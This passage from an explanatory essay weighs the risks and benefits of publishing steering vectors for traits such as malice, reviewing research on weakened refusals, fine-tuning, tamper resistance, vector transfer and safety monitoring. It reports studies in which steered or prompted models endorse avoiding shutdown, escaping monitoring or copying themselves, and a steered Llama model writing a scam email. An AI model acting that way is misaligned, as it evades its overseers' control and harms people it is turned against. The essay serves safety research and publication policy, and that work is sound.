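In the example, r·v is −2, so v* is (3, 0, 0). Steering with v* at the same strength gives (3.5, 2, 5), the score stays at 2, and the model refuses again. Removing the refusal direction has less effect in real models. When Li and colleagues did this to their vectors, the average change in the success rate shrank by only 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, got much better results by learning which direction to remove instead of using the known refusal direction. Their method, CAST, searches for a direction whose removal restores refusals of harmful requests, with the constraints that the vector must keep its intended effect and the model must not start refusing harmless requests. When a candidate violates either constraint, CAST increases the penalty for violating it.

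The tests used vectors for accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, averaged over these three behaviours and seven scenarios, six of which used trick prompts.

| Condition | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
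| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed (CAST) | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

With the learned direction removed, both Qwen models were safer than without steering. The corrected vectors had, on average, 88 to 113 per cent of the original effect, depending on the model. Refusals of borderline but harmless requests rose by about four percentage points at most. In one test on Llama, dropping both constraints raised refusals of these requests by 50 percentage points.

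Much of the accidental harm is therefore avoidable, at least for these behaviours. Malice may be harder to correct than self-awareness. Self-awareness does not require a model to help with crimes, but a model that has taken on a malicious character might help with them as part of that character. Removing the willingness to help could then also remove some of the malice. The correction also does not stop a misuser, who would use an uncorrected vector.

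Li and Kasneci found another way that well-meaning users can make a model less safe. In the Qwen models, adding the vectors caused most of the damage, and subtracting them usually made the models safer. In Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting them could also weaken refusals, by up to 23.6 percentage points under one kind of trick prompt. A company that subtracts a published malice vector to make its chatbot kinder should therefore check that the chatbot still refuses harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues recommend retesting a steered model whenever the vector or its strength changes.

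### Harmless fine-tuning has the same fault

Fine-tuning seems no safer than steering. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary instructions, its share of worst-rated replies rose to 16.1 per cent. Compliance under the JSON steering vector was 11.5 per cent. The two tests used different requests and scoring, so these figures don't show that steering is safer, but the damage seems to be of the same order.

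This reply holds only if the company would otherwise have fine-tuned. Without a vector, a misuser would look for another way to get a harmful model, but a company that wants a friendlier model could most easily write a system prompt.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 companies want a more flattering chatbot. Seventy write a prompt, which leaves their chatbots answering 1 per cent of harmful requests, and 30 fine-tune, which raises the figure to 16 per cent. If every chatbot receives the same number of harmful requests, the average is 5.5 per cent. Somebody then publishes a sycophancy vector, and chatbots that use it answer 12 per cent. If 20 of the companies that wrote prompts and 10 of those that fine-tuned switch to the vector, the average rises to 7.3 per cent. It rises because the 10 that gave up fine-tuning cut their chatbots' rate only from 16 to 12 per cent, while the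 20 that gave up prompting raised theirs from 1 to 12 per cent.

The figure for prompting is the weakest part of this example. A prompt that asks for flattery may also weaken refusals, and none of the studies of steering's side effects compares how much prompting and steering do so. If prompts weakened refusals as much as steering does, publishing a vector would add almost no accidental risk.

### Models that resist fine-tuning

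Cheap fine-tuning is a useful baseline only while it works. Developers have two main ways to make it harder. They can use tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make later harmful training fail, or they can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

According to Casper and colleagues (March 2026), tamper-resistant training did not yet work well. Developers of these defences often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best survived only several hundred training steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights), and ordinary safety training failed within dozens. The more resistant defences tended to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

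Filtering the training data has worked better. Some models trained on filtered data have resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning on the removed subject. In one project, the filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. But Wallace and colleagues found the filtering in gpt-oss ineffective, and a filtered model can still answer questions about a subject it never learned if someone gives it a textbook to read. Casper and colleagues also point out that several thousand steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the main obstacle, if there is one, might be finding suitable training examples.

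Steering does not retrain the model, so a defence against training might not stop it. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) describes releasing a deliberately fragile model, in which small amounts of further training either fail to change the behaviour or ruin the model's general abilities. Hoscilowicz regards this as a deterrent at best. A steering vector would leave the fragile weights unchanged. Other defences add noise to the activations during training, which could plausibly make a model harder to steer as well.

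Nobody seems to have settled the question by experiment. Casper and colleagues list steering among the kinds of tampering that a full risk assessment should cover, but they report that research on tamper resistance has concentrated on fine-tuning. As of their review, researchers had not tested tamper-resistant training against attacks on a model's internal activations, or against pruning, merging and several other modifications. gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model with published results from harmful fine-tuning done before release.

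If a developer released a model that resisted fine-tuning but not steering, a published malice vector for it could add real risk. Without the option of a $2.50 training run, a misuser would have to fall back on a system prompt or a home-made vector. If the model also refused to play a malicious character, the misuser would have very little except the published vector.

### Why malice is harder to filter out than weapons knowledge

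Keeping a model ignorant of harmful material is unlikely to make it incapable of malice. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering an entire field of science or engineering out of the training data can give durable protection, but filtering to prevent simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or a readiness to answer harmful requests, does not.

Cruelty and deceit are harder to remove from training data than instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, partly because they appear in so many kinds of text, including novels, court reports, histories, family advice columns and political arguments. A developer who removed all the text containing them would have little left, and the resulting model would probably be bad at recognising a scam or comforting somebody whose partner lies to them. The pathogen instructions appear in a fairly limited set of technical documents,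 and a chatbot that has never seen them can still help with nearly everything its users want.

The risk also depends on how much a misuser has to add to the model. If a model never learned how to grow a pathogen, an attacker has to supply many specific facts and get them all right, whereas a model that understands malice but doesn't act on it lacks only the disposition. Bas and Novak's vectors fit this account, since they shifted dispositions but could not supply facts.

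A model also acquires the knowledge behind a trait early. The quotations that activate GPT-4o's "toxic persona" feature, for example, are of a kind found in ordinary text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts vectors for four personas from copies of OLMo-3 7B saved during pretraining, when a model learns from a vast body of text, before its developer trains it to behave as an assistant. Safety training comes later and mostly discourages a character that the model could already portray.

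Developers may be able to make a trait harder to bring out even if they can't delete it. But the most likely outcome over the next few years is a model that is hard to teach about weapons and still fairly easy to make cruel. For such a model, the usual defence of publication, that fine-tuning can already do the same harm, would still mostly hold for a malice vector. It would be weak for a vector that restored dangerous knowledge, if one could exist.

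### Services that allow steering or training but not both

Customers of a hosted model reach it through the provider's interface and can do only what the provider's software permits. Hoscilowicz observes that withholding the weights is the only widely deployed way for a developer to keep control of a model while denying it to attackers. Some providers also fine-tune the model on training examples that customers submit, as OpenAI did in the GPT-3.5 Turbo service that Qi and colleagues used in 2023.

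A vector file is useless on a service where customers can change the model's behavior only by writing prompts or submitting training examples. The provider can screen those examples, but Casper and colleagues describe detecting disguised harmful ones as an unsolved problem. The malicious replies a researcher used to compute a vector could therefore be more useful to a customer of this service than the vector.

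The literature describes far fewer services that offer steering without training. In 2025, Korznikov and colleagues used one run by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The service let the public steer Llama 3.1 8B with labelled features from an autoencoder. When they turned up the branding feature at the default settings, the model said it would not really write a scam email, then wrote one asking for the reader's social security number.

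A researcher's malice vector would not have helped a customer of that service unless it matched one of the features on offer, though knowing which feature was harmful would have. The fine-tuning argument still holds here, because anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B and retrain it.

The comparison with fine-tuning would fail for a closed model whose provider let customers upload steering vectors but not fine-tune. If the model ignored malicious prompts, a published vector made for it might be the only practical way to make it malicious. The provider could monitor for such a vector, though, and few outsiders could make one unless the service also let them read the model's activations.

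| What the customer can do | Use of a published vector | Does "they could fine-tune anyway" apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange text only | None | No, but the vector adds nothing either |
| Exchange text and submit training examples | None | Yes, within the limits of the provider's screening |
| Steer with the provider's own features | Only if it identifies one of them | Only if the weights are available elsewhere |
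| Upload vectors | Full, if it fits the model | Only if the weights are available elsewhere |
| Run the weights on their own or rented machines | Full, if it fits the model | Yes, unless the model resists fine-tuning |

Future deployments could fall between these categories. Casper and colleagues discuss split deployment, in which some of a model's layers run on the customer's device and the rest on the provider's server. The customer could presumably add a vector to the activations computed on their device, but full fine-tuning would be difficult without the remaining layers. A developer could in principle prevent both steering and fine-tuning by releasing a model in an encrypted form that people can run but not alter. However, current methods for running encrypted networks only work for models with up to tens of millions of parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of a small chatbot.

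### Moving a vector to another model

A steering vector that worked in any model would be far more dangerous than one that works only in the model it came from, because it would stay useful as models changed and might affect models whose owners had never published anything.

There is some evidence that steering vectors transfer between related models. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Cao and colleagues that vectors could carry over between models with the same architecture, particularly for concepts such as power-seeking. Power-seeking is closer to a character trait than reasoning is, and the reasoning vectors in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* kept about a third of their effect. Zeng and colleagues could not obtain a vector for a harmful trait from gpt-oss-20b by the standard procedure, but they obtained one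 from a related fine-tuned version. It worked in the original model, although some refusals remained in the model's written reasoning. They leave open whether their results would carry over to unrelated models.

Between different architectures, a vector needs translating first, as *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) explains. The usual tool is a matrix M that converts one model's activations into the other's:

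v_B = M v_A

If model A has three activations and model B has two, the matrix M that maps A's activations to B's has two rows and three columns. With rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 1), M turns A's formality vector (3, −2, 0) into (3, −4). Whether (3, −4) makes model B more formal depends on how accurate the mapping is and whether model B represents formality in a similar way.

Steering vectors can transfer poorly even between two models from one developer. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, a vector computed in Gemma 2 2B steered that model towards Bulgarian with 31 per cent accuracy, compared with 1 per cent for a vector translated from the larger Gemma 2 9B. For Czech, the figures were 42 and 2 per cent. Vectors for languages that are more common in online text transferred better. If the same holds for traits, a malice vector might transfer better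 than a Bulgarian one, since malice is common in training text, but the experiment did not cover traits.

Outsiders can't translate a vector for use in a closed model, because working out M requires recording both models' activations on the same texts, and they can't record the closed model's. Even with a perfect translation, they couldn't add the vector. The people who could do both are the provider's staff, customers of a service that exposes the model's internals, and thieves who have stolen the weights. Staff and thieves could also fine-tune the model, so the argument that the vector adds little risk because harmful fine-tuning is already cheap does apply to them.

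Someone could still use a published vector against a closed model indirectly, by steering an open-weight model, collecting its malicious replies and submitting them to the closed model's fine-tuning service. But a system prompt would produce such replies more easily and usually in better prose, and the provider would screen both sets the same way. On this evidence, a published vector poses almost no direct threat to closed models.

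Transfer matters more for newer open-weight models. If methods for translating vectors between models improved, a malice vector for Llama 3.1 8B would still be useful after people moved on to another model. The researcher would then have to count harm over many years and models, although a misuser would probably still find it easier to compute a new vector.

### The same controls for owners and misusers

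Developers want people to be able to change how their models behave, and steering, fine-tuning and prompting all depend on this. Hoscilowicz separates "authorized steerability", the ability of builders and legitimate users to get the behaviour they intend, from "unauthorized steerability", the ability of attackers to get behaviour the builders forbid. A model needs a lot of authorized steerability to be safe and very little unauthorized steerability to be secure. He argues that developers of open-weight models currently can't provide one kind without the other.

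His experiment used short additions to the prompt, not vectors. He gave Qwen3 models 76 scenarios designed to elicit actions such as avoiding shutdown, escaping monitoring or copying themselves. One addition encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the task, and the other told it to be transparent and accept being overruled. A second model judged how often the replies proposed or endorsed these actions.

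| Qwen3 model | With the harmful addition | With the protective addition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before instruction training | 65.91% | 23.53% | 42.38 points |
| 4B, after instruction training | 71.83% | 4.23% | 67.60 points |
| 30B, before instruction training | 60.00% | 25.35% | 34.65 points |
| 30B, after instruction training | 81.69% | 2.82% | 78.87 points |

Instruction training made both models much easier to steer away from undesirable replies, but also easier to steer towards them. Adding the harmful vector to the larger model produced undesirable replies in 60 per cent of cases before that training and in about 82 per cent afterwards. The two models' rates of 4.23 and 2.82 per cent differ by about one scenario, so the table doesn't show that larger models are easier to steer away from undesirable replies.

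Model size may matter more for steering vectors than for fine-tuning. In the Qwen models Li and colleagues studied, the same degree of alignment with the refusal direction changed how often harmful requests succeeded more in the 32-billion-parameter model than in the smaller ones. If that trend continues, vectors will become more useful to anyone who wants to control strong models, whether for good or harmful purposes.

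The experiment shows that current models respond to both kinds of instruction, but it doesn't prove that they must. CAST is a small counterexample, since Li and Kasneci kept the effect a legitimate user wanted and removed most of the effect an attacker could exploit. A developer might likewise train a model to follow instructions about tone but not instructions to deceive, and safety training already attempts something similar.

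The harder problem is that open weights give every user the same controls, whereas a hosted service can give its engineers controls that it denies to customers. A company that downloads a model to subtract malice has the same access as a fraudster who wants to add it, and only the sign of the steering coefficient α differs. If a developer could somehow make the activations impossible to steer, that would stop the fraudster, but it would also prevent the company from using steering to repair a model that careless fine-tuning had made malicious.

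## What publication gains, and what can be held back

Defenders can subtract a malice vector to make a chatbot kinder. They can also use trait vectors to monitor a model, screen its training data, or stop it from picking up a bad trait while it learns something else. But most researchers who tested these uses computed their own vectors, so the benefit of publishing a harmful vector file may be as small as the risk.

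### Monitoring models and screening data

Lambert explains that a company can also compute the score that can reveal steering, s = (v·h) / ‖v‖, at the last token of the prompt. A high score predicts that the reply will show the trait strongly, so the company can flag the conversation before the model writes anything.

The same arithmetic can screen training data. Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a model on customer-service transcripts without making it more formal. With the formality vector (3, −2, 0), a transcript whose activations average (4, 1, 3) scores (12 − 2) / 3.6, or about 2.8. The model's own reply to that customer, whose activations average (1, 3, 3), scores about −0.8. The transcript is much more formal than the model's usual style, so the company might leave it out. With a malice vector, this method might catch harmful examples that look acceptable to a language model reading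 the text. Lambert describes both uses but did not test them.

Publishing this kind of detector also publishes a way to steer the model, because both use v. Relabelling the file as a kindness vector doesn't help either, because reversing its sign may still produce malice. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) warns that a direction that improves safety may increase unsafe behaviour when applied with the opposite sign.

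### Adding a trait so that the model need not learn it

A company can also add a malice vector while it fine-tunes a model, then remove the vector. As a simplified example, suppose the training examples have a malice level of 5 and the model's replies have a level of 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would push the model towards 5. If the vector adds 4 during training, the replies already match the examples, so training does little to make the model itself more malicious. If the vector adds 6, the replies overshoot to 7, and training pushes the model's own malice down.

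*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an "evil" vector in Qwen 2.5 7B. After fine-tuning on moderately malicious examples, the model scored 34.3 out of 100 for malice without the vector and 1.3 with it. With intensely malicious training examples, the vector reduced the score from 91.7 to 33.3. A random vector and a sycophancy vector of the same length barely helped, so a defender needs a vector for the right trait.

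The protection also interfered with harmless learning. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious examples in capital letters to represent a harmless habit that a company might want to teach. Without protection, 99.4 per cent of the model's output was in capitals, compared with 50.8 per cent with the vector at its usual strength. Stronger settings blocked nearly all the malice but also blocked the capitals.

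Defenders, like misusers, can often use a prompt instead of a vector. When Grant and colleagues instructed the model to be malicious during training and then removed the instruction, its malice scores were 2.0 and 31.6, about the same as with the vector. The vector was much better at repairing an already malicious model. In one such test, it lowered the score by 61 points compared with unprotected training, while the prompts lowered it by less than one point.

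Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that this kind of training can also change a model's refusals. They tested vectors for sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 72.3 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench after training on hallucinated answers without a vector, but with only 4.4 per cent after training with the strongest vector, though it still made things up in most replies. The sycophancy vector raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent, although a different test showed a small improvement. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes could be chance.

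### Borrowed vectors against sycophancy

A defender may not need a vector for the harmful trait. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy with vectors that other researchers had released for general roles, including Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge. They compared these with a vector computed specifically for sycophancy from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

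In each test question, a user stated an opinion on a philosophical issue and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched the opinion. Kelkar and colleagues measured the model's preference as

score = log p(agreeing answer) − log p(other answer)

where p is the probability the model gives to each answer. Qwen 3 32B's average score was 3.00, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of agreeing. The purpose-built vector lowered the average to 1.03, or odds of about 3 to 1. The table also shows the change in how often each model chose the agreeing answer, in percentage points.

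| Vector | Gemma 2 27B: score | Gemma 2 27B: agreeing answers | Qwen 3 32B: score | Qwen 3 32B: agreeing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

Averaged over the three roles, the borrowed role vectors had 68 per cent of the purpose-built vector's effect on the score in Gemma and 98 per cent in Qwen. In the models' actual choices, however, the role vectors reduced agreement slightly more than the purpose-built one did in Gemma, but only about 62 per cent as much in Qwen. The Judge vector made Qwen less sure of the agreeing answer but seldom changed its choice. Random vectors also lowered Qwen's score considerably, so part of the effect in Qwen may come from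 disturbing the model.

The role vectors did not seem to make the model contradict everything. Qwen still answered correctly on all 16 factual claims in a small additional test when steered with the Skeptic or Judge vector. But Kelkar and colleagues needed sycophancy questions to choose the steering strength, and a role's name did not reliably predict its vector's effect. The Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced sycophancy in Gemma when added, but in Qwen when subtracted. The main test covered only agreement with opinions, not flattery.

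Even with these limits, the result weakens the case for publishing a sycophancy vector. A library of vectors for ordinary roles may provide much of the defensive benefit while being less helpful to someone who wants to misuse it. Adding the Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator vectors hardly made Gemma more sycophantic, although subtracting the Skeptic vector might do so.

### Estimating how often a model does harm

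A model that refuses a harmful request in one test may comply if someone asks a thousand times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 313 harmful requests. The model complied with 1.6 per cent of them in its most likely reply, but 74 per cent got at least one harmful reply when the model was sampled 10,000 times per request.

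Sampling that many replies is expensive, so Angell and colleagues steered a copy of the model towards harm and corrected for the steering afterwards. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The estimated chance of a harmful reply is

estimate = (1/k) Σ yᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th of k replies from the steered model, and yᵢ is 1 if a second model classifies the reply as harmful and 0 if not. The original model produces that exact reply with probability p(xᵢ), and the steered model with probability q(xᵢ).

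Suppose the only possible harmful reply has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in the steered one. A sample of 1,000 steered replies will contain about 100 harmful ones. Weighting each by 0.0001 / 0.1, or 0.001, gives a total of about 0.1, and dividing that by 1,000 gives the original model's probability, 0.0001. A sample of 1,000 replies from the original model would contain no harmful reply about 90 per cent of the time.

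If the steering is too strong, the steered model produces replies that the original model would almost never give, and the estimate becomes erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the two models' predictions, steered only the start of each reply, and searched for settings that gave steady estimates. Their results matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

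They used a refusal direction for the harmful requests and trait vectors to estimate rates of sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 leading questions for each trait. The saving was greatest when the bad behaviour was rarest. They did not test malice, but the same method should work if a malice vector makes malicious replies more likely while keeping them similar to replies the original model could produce.

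The estimates also showed how sensitive models are to wording. Rephrasing one abusive request raised Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful reply from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A developer could use such estimates to predict the worst cases among requests it has not tested. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates could also guide someone searching for wordings that get past a model's safeguards.

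The developer of a closed model can do all this without a published vector, because it has the weights and can compute its own. Angell and colleagues also suggest that a prompt or a fine-tune could produce the unsafe copy.

### What other researchers reused

Chen and colleagues' published procedure made much of this work possible. Tang and colleagues ran it unmodified, Grant and colleagues trained on examples from its public repository, and Angell and colleagues adopted its test questions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) used adding a vector during training as a comparison in nine experimental set-ups. All four computed their own vectors. Only Kelkar and colleagues relied on finished vector files, and those were for harmless roles.

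Outside researchers also found problems that the original researchers had missed. According to Tang and colleagues, earlier tests of adding a vector during training measured only whether the model kept its general abilities, so they could not have revealed the changes in refusals. Publishing the procedure was enough to make that discovery possible.

A vector file is still useful for checking a surprising result. If another researcher computes the vector herself and it has no effect, she can't tell whether she made a mistake or the original claim was wrong. Testing the original file would help her find out. The file would also help a small company that wants to monitor a model but has nobody who can compute the vector.

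### What each release gives away

The table compares six things the researcher could publish about her malice vector. The last column assumes that the items in the rows above are already public.

| Release | What a defender gains | What a misuser saves | What withholding it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | A warning that the trait can be produced | Doubt about whether steering works | Keeps a new weakness quiet for a while, at the cost of outside checks |
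| Procedure | A method that works on other models | The work of inventing it | Almost nothing for the standard method; more for a new way round refusals |
| Contrasting prompts | A closer replication | Perhaps an hour of writing | Little, unless ordinary prompts fail |
| Vector file | An exact check and a ready-made monitor | About half a day of computing, and the skill to do it | Deters beginners; deters experts only if the vector is hard to compute |
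| Searchable feature dictionary | A way to look for traits nobody thought to test | The cost of training an autoencoder and searching it | Protects the other harmful directions, but not a vector already released |
| Fine-tuned malicious model | A realistic subject for experiments | The training run and the work of assembling examples | Keeps a finished malicious chatbot from people who can't train one |

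The researcher can also publish her file without its recommended layer and strength, which would hinder beginners more than skilled defenders.

### What researchers and companies have withheld

Some researchers already separate the method from the harmful file. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) promises to share all the code needed to replicate its results, but not specific settings that could weaken the safeguards of models in use. *HyperSteer* (2025) instead acknowledges that people could use steering to bypass safeguards or make a model persuade maliciously, and recommends responsible use and audits. Withholding a file should help most when the standard procedure can't produce the vector. Even then, it may only delay others, since Zeng and colleagues recovered such a vector by starting from one for a related fine-tuned model.

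Goodfire, whose public steering service Korznikov and colleagues tested, removed features it considered harmful. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that the company removed about 30 per cent of the features in its dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5 per cent of those for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures include dead features, which are never active. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crime. According to McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, the company also monitored users' inputs and the model's outputs, and safety researchers could ask for the removed features.

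Goodfire took these precautions even though it did not think releasing dictionaries for current open-weight models would meaningfully increase risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because it considered the models too weak. It also removed toxic features from the downloadable dictionary for the larger model. Otherwise, anyone could have bypassed the filter by taking the directions from the file. But filtering by subject did not catch the corporate-branding feature that led Llama 3.1 8B to write a scam email, and that feature was still available on the service.

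Researchers have been more open with harmful fine-tunes. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) released the code, harmful training examples and misaligned models from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Their fine-tunes of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 18 to 39 per cent of the time, and less than 1 per cent of answers were incoherent. An earlier model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 6 per cent of the time, and 33 per cent of its answers were incoherent. One reader thanked them because the "misaligned" models that amateurs had posted did not seem to work. A careful scientific release can therefore be more useful than what is already online, including to someone who wants to misuse it.

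Another reader objected that the harmful examples were in plain text, so automated scrapers could collect them. Turner and colleagues thought harm was unlikely but compressed the files, and later users describe them as password-protected. A third reader had suggested encrypting such files and printing the password next to them. This would stop a simple scraper but still let people open the files.

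The worry was that developers would accidentally train future models on the examples. In *We built a tool to protect your dataset from simple scrapers*, Alex Turner (2025) explains that Anthropic found about 250,000 transcripts from one of its safety experiments in the training data for Claude 4. An early version of the model then made up details based on the experiment's fictional scenarios. Turner's tool puts a dataset behind a basic check for automated visitors and adds a marker that developers can use to exclude it from training. He warns that the tool won't stop sophisticated scrapers.

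Others have followed this practice. The Hugging Face page *em bad medical narrow* offers a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice but does not repost the training examples, out of respect for their original password protection. *Emergent Misalignment Organisms* restricts access to four new sets of harmful advice for the same reason. Withholding examples while posting the model does little to stop someone who wants that model today, but it makes more sense as protection for later models.

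### Caution and openness

These restrictions are also evidence that norms can spread, which is one argument for withholding even a vector that adds little risk. If researchers routinely post every harmful vector, a later researcher who finds a much stronger one may post it without stopping to check. Small increases in risk can also add up, as in the earlier example where eight releases each helped five people. Vectors are also improving. The trained sets in Heyman and Vandeputte's tests matched or beat prompts, so a rule that researchers justified by the weakness of standard vectors fits them poorly.

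The case for openness is that withholding vectors mainly affects people who lack the time or skill to compute their own, many of whom are students, independent researchers and small companies. A well-funded criminal group can compute its own. Offering files on request, as Goodfire did, keeps them available for research, but somebody has to judge each applicant, and a newcomer without a university address may find it hard to qualify. Restrictions can also mislead the public by making an easily reproduced vector look like a dangerous secret.

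People disagree most about publishing vectors that are hard to reproduce, because without the file, other researchers can't check the result and misusers can't easily get the same effect. For an ordinary malice vector in an older model, the procedure for making it already gives defenders most of what they need, and the researcher loses little by either posting the file or withholding it.

### EU rules for modified models

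European law gives the researcher little guidance on this choice. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on who counts as the provider of a general-purpose AI model under the EU's AI Act. As a rough criterion, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 million processor-hours to train, the threshold would be 1 million. Harmful fine-tuning can use far less, as when Volkov removed Llama 3's safeguards in 45 minutes on one processor.

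Steering uses no training computation, and LoRA fine-tuning uses far too little to reach the threshold, so by this criterion neither would make someone the provider of a new model, however malicious the result. The threshold can identify a company that has substantially retrained a model, but it doesn't measure danger. The Act separately bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques in ways that cause significant harm. That ban has no computing threshold, so it could apply to someone who runs a steered chatbot to defraud people.
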